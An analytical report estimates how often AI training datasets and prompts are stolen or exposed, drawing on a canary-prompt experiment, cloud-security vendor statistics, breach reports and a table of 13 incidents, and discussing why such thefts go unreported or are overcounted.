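The best evidence that AI companies overlook thefts comes from an experiment by Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing canaries, which included web links and working AWS keys to empty accounts. Each canary appeared in only one prompt, so if anyone used it, Dragos knew which prompt they had read and where that prompt had been sent.

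KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that between July and November 2026, attackers were stealing prompts from three companies that host AI models. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, although the earliest theft was in mid-July. In the largest case, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys.

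The attackers tested some keys within hours. They listed the accounts' storage buckets, searched for more credentials, and then tried to turn on AI models. The accounts were empty, so the experiment couldn't show whether the attackers would copy a dataset they found.

Some companies and individuals read the prompts without breaking in. Sellers on an open marketplace for AI services offered low prices and recorded their customers' requests. A Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos did not name, opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. It opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests marked as not to be stored or collected.

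Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt containing a link, somebody posted the link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the laboratory only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy. An opened link alone would not show this, because a program might open it to answer the prompt.

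OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to other companies' models, responded by removing three providers. It also stopped offering 125 model connections as retaining no data, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Dragos*. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the removed providers were the three that had been breached.

Prompts on their way to a model differ from a stored training dataset, though developers do collect them for training, as Cursor did with its agent traces. We also can't calculate a rate from the three breaches without knowing how many hosting companies Dragos tested. Three is probably an undercount even for those companies, because a canary only reveals thieves who use it, and someone who just trained a model on the stolen prompts would not have set off an alarm. The experiment does show that thefts can be absent from companies' announcements for months, since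 without it none of the three victims would have had anything to announce.

### How many open stores contain training data

No scan has measured how often training datasets are exposed or stolen, and the usual methods could not easily do so. Cable et al. and Zukas both sorted files by name and type without opening them. That works for private keys and database copies, but training data often consists of ordinary images, text or tables, so a folder of X-rays for training looks like a hospital's archive. To tell them apart, a scanner would need to open the files, which could be illegal and would intrude on the patients' privacy.

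Security vendors can look inside their customers' storage with permission. One vendor, Tenable, found sensitive data in 16.7% of buckets on AWS, 6.5% on Google Cloud and 3.2% on Azure between October 2024 and March 2025, according to CIO Dive. These figures don't measure how often buckets contain training data, since a payroll file would count as sensitive and a dataset of street photographs might not.

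Vendors' figures are more informative about weaknesses. Tenable found that 54% of organisations kept at least one credential in the settings for an AWS service that runs packaged software. Storing credentials there makes it easier for an intruder to get from a program to the data it uses, but the figure doesn't measure how many intruders have done so.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) examined September 2026 data from thousands of organisations. It found that 30% of AWS users with active permanent keys had keys more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. In 60% of organisations, some software included packages released less than a day earlier, so many organisations do not consistently apply the waiting period that would have kept out the infected version of LiteLLM.

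The same study found that 55% of organisations on AWS used a data perimeter, up from 40% a year before. A data perimeter is a set of rules that accept requests only from trusted accounts or networks. But Datadog counted any organisation with one suitable condition in one policy, so a developer that protected only one of its many buckets would still count. Only 2.3% had created a perimeter with AWS's organisation-wide rules for their own identities, and 0.4% with the equivalent rules for storage and other resources.

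Both companies sell products that find or fix these problems, so they benefit if the problems look serious. But their samples may understate the problems, because organisations that already pay for security monitoring are probably more careful than average. Neither sample consists of AI developers, and many of the organisations may never have trained a model.

### What breach reports count

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) is one of the largest collections of data on breaches. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, including 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026). *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (Verizon, 2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw and 48% involved a third party, such as a supplier.

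The release also reports a large increase in "shadow AI", Verizon's term for employees using AI tools that their employer hasn't approved. Verizon ranks it as the third most common type of accidental data leak. For example, an employee might paste a confidential document into a chatbot. This sends data to an AI company, whereas training datasets are usually stolen from one. Verdict emphasises another type of AI-related breach, in which attackers use AI to exploit weaknesses in any kind of company.

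The 22,000 breaches in Verizon's report could include thefts of training datasets, but the published findings don't identify them as such. The report uses data from 2025, so it can't include the breaches at Mercor or Fireworks. The share of breaches involving third parties matters to AI developers that rely on outside annotators and hosting companies, although Verizon measured it across all industries.

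In the 2026 edition of IBM's annual study of breach costs, detection, escalation and lost business accounted for 63% of the cost of a breach. IBM discusses AI as a tool that makes attacks cheaper and helps defenders respond faster. The study covers only breaches that have already happened, so its cost figures can't be used to estimate how likely a breach is. They also don't list the cost of losing a training dataset separately.

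AI incident databases seem better suited to the question, but their entry titles can mislead. The OECD entry *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* concerns at least seven lawsuits over contractors' personal information, including biometric data and screenshots. It does not describe the theft of a customer's training dataset. A count based on titles would therefore include an unconfirmed theft of training data. An AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD warns that the database does not represent its official views.

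### The known incidents compared

The table lists 13 incidents, most of them from earlier sections. The year is when the incident happened or when a researcher found it. "Access" means the company confirmed that an intruder had reached the data but did not say whether the intruder copied it.

| Owner | Year | Reported size | Type | Who confirmed it | Training data involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
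| Clearview AI | 2020 | 70,000 videos | Exposure | SpiderSilk | Possibly |
| Microsoft | 2023 | 38 TB | Exposure | Wiz and Microsoft | None identified among the private files |
| Veritone | 2024 | 552 GB | Exposure | UpGuard | Yes, amount unknown |
| Hugging Face | 2024 | Not published | Access | Hugging Face | Not reported; credentials |
| WotNot | 2024 | 346,000 files | Exposure | Cybernews and WotNot | No |
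| Unnamed company using Ray | 2025 | 240 GB, compressed | Exposure | Oligo | Yes, with code and models |
| Suno | 2025 | 55 million email addresses | Confirmed theft | Suno (breach) and Have I Been Pwned (customer data) | Notes about it, but no recordings reported |
| Mercor | 2026 | Up to 4 TB, according to the attackers | Confirmed breach, claimed theft | Mercor (breach only) | Claimed |
| Hugging Face | 2026 | "A limited set of internal datasets" | Access | Hugging Face | Unknown |
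| 302.ai | 2026 | 22.7 TB | Exposure | Cybernews | No; chats and users' files |
| Fireworks | 2026 | Not published | Confirmed theft | Fireworks | Yes, fragments of datasets |
| Cursor | 2026 | Traces from under 0.05% of users | Confirmed theft | Cursor | Arguably |
| Uber | 2026 | 149,346 people | Confirmed theft | Uber | Not reported |

Training datasets were clearly present in three cases, those of Veritone, Fireworks and the company using Ray. Of these, only Fireworks suffered a confirmed theft, and it is not certain that the datasets were among the stolen data. Greig writes that the criminals stole "AI-specific data", but says only that they gained access to the datasets. In Cursor's case, the copying is clearer, but it is less certain that the copied data was training data.

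No one has identified much, if any, private training data in the largest exposures, so ranking incidents by size would be a poor way to find the worst losses of training data.

The amount of data involved is also much better known for exposures than for thefts. A researcher who finds open storage can measure it, and the table gives a size in bytes for four of the six exposures. The only comparable size for a theft, Mercor's 4 TB, came from the attackers. Victims prefer to report how many people or accounts were affected, which doesn't show how much of a dataset a thief obtained.

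Six of the 13 incidents date from 2026, but this isn't good evidence that theft is increasing. The incidents are cases that became public and seemed relevant to AI, not a random sample. Journalists now pay closer attention to AI companies, and at least two of the six incidents from 2026, those at Fireworks and Cursor, are connected.

### Why thefts go unreported

Most laws that require companies to report breaches cover personal data rather than datasets in general. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must normally tell the regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. US state laws generally require notice when someone obtains particular kinds of personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number.

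The X-ray firm would probably have to report the theft of scans that included patients' names. A developer that lost a million expert-written mathematical solutions might not have to, even if they had cost far more to produce. Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to disclose cyberattacks that they judge important to investors, whatever data the attackers took. This rule doesn't apply to most privately owned start-ups. Contracts may oblige a start-up to tell its customers, but the customers don't have to tell anyone else.

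Even when a company reports a theft, it may not disclose that the stolen files were training data. Notices usually list the types of personal information involved, because that is what the affected people need to know. If a thief copied driver's licence images that a company was using to train a document reader, the notice might mention only driver's licences.

Many exposures may never become public. A researcher can report an open bucket privately, and the owner can close it without an announcement. Companies also can't disclose thefts they haven't noticed, and thefts are most likely to go unnoticed where nobody has turned on data-access logging.

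### Why some counts are too high

Adding up attackers' claims would probably overstate the total, although Suno's hacker gave too low a number of customers. Unconfirmed claims are best listed separately from a count of thefts, without assuming that they are false.

News reports can describe almost any leak at an AI company as a training-data breach. Chats, source code and contractors' records may be useful for training a model, but the same is true of most text on a company's computers. A count should include such material only if the owner had prepared it for training or was keeping it for that purpose. This rule excludes the chats at 302.ai and leaves Cursor's traces as a borderline case.

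The same theft may also be counted several times. Fireworks, Cursor and Notion each announced losses connected with Fireworks, and Uber's breach may be related. A researcher could reasonably count four affected companies but might count only two intrusions. Readers of the open-bucket estimates would also overcount if they treated every public bucket as a mistake or every exposure as a theft.

### What range the figures allow

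The lower end of the range is one confirmed theft involving training datasets, at Fireworks, or two if Cursor's traces count. At least two exposures, at Veritone and on the open Ray server, also included training datasets. If the attackers' claims about customers' data at Mercor are true, that would add another theft, which could be much larger.

The figures don't set a useful upper limit. If one in 10,000 of the buckets in Zukas's census held a private training dataset, about 54 would have been open at once, and if the share were one in 100, more than 5,300 would have been. Both shares are hypothetical, and no published scan shows which is closer. Multiplying these counts by a copying rate from the honeybucket experiments would add another guess, because those decoys held small files under names chosen to attract visitors.

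The evidence therefore shows that such thefts have happened, but not that they happen every week or are becoming more common. It also can't show whether training datasets are stolen more or less often than other company data of similar value.

A few changes would narrow the range. Regulators could ask companies whether stolen files were part of a training dataset, and publish the totals without naming the victims. Security vendors could ask customers to label the buckets that hold training data, then report how many were open and how many had unexplained downloads. Researchers could repeat the honeybucket experiment with several terabytes of realistic but worthless training data, and record how many visitors took a sample and how many tried to copy it all.
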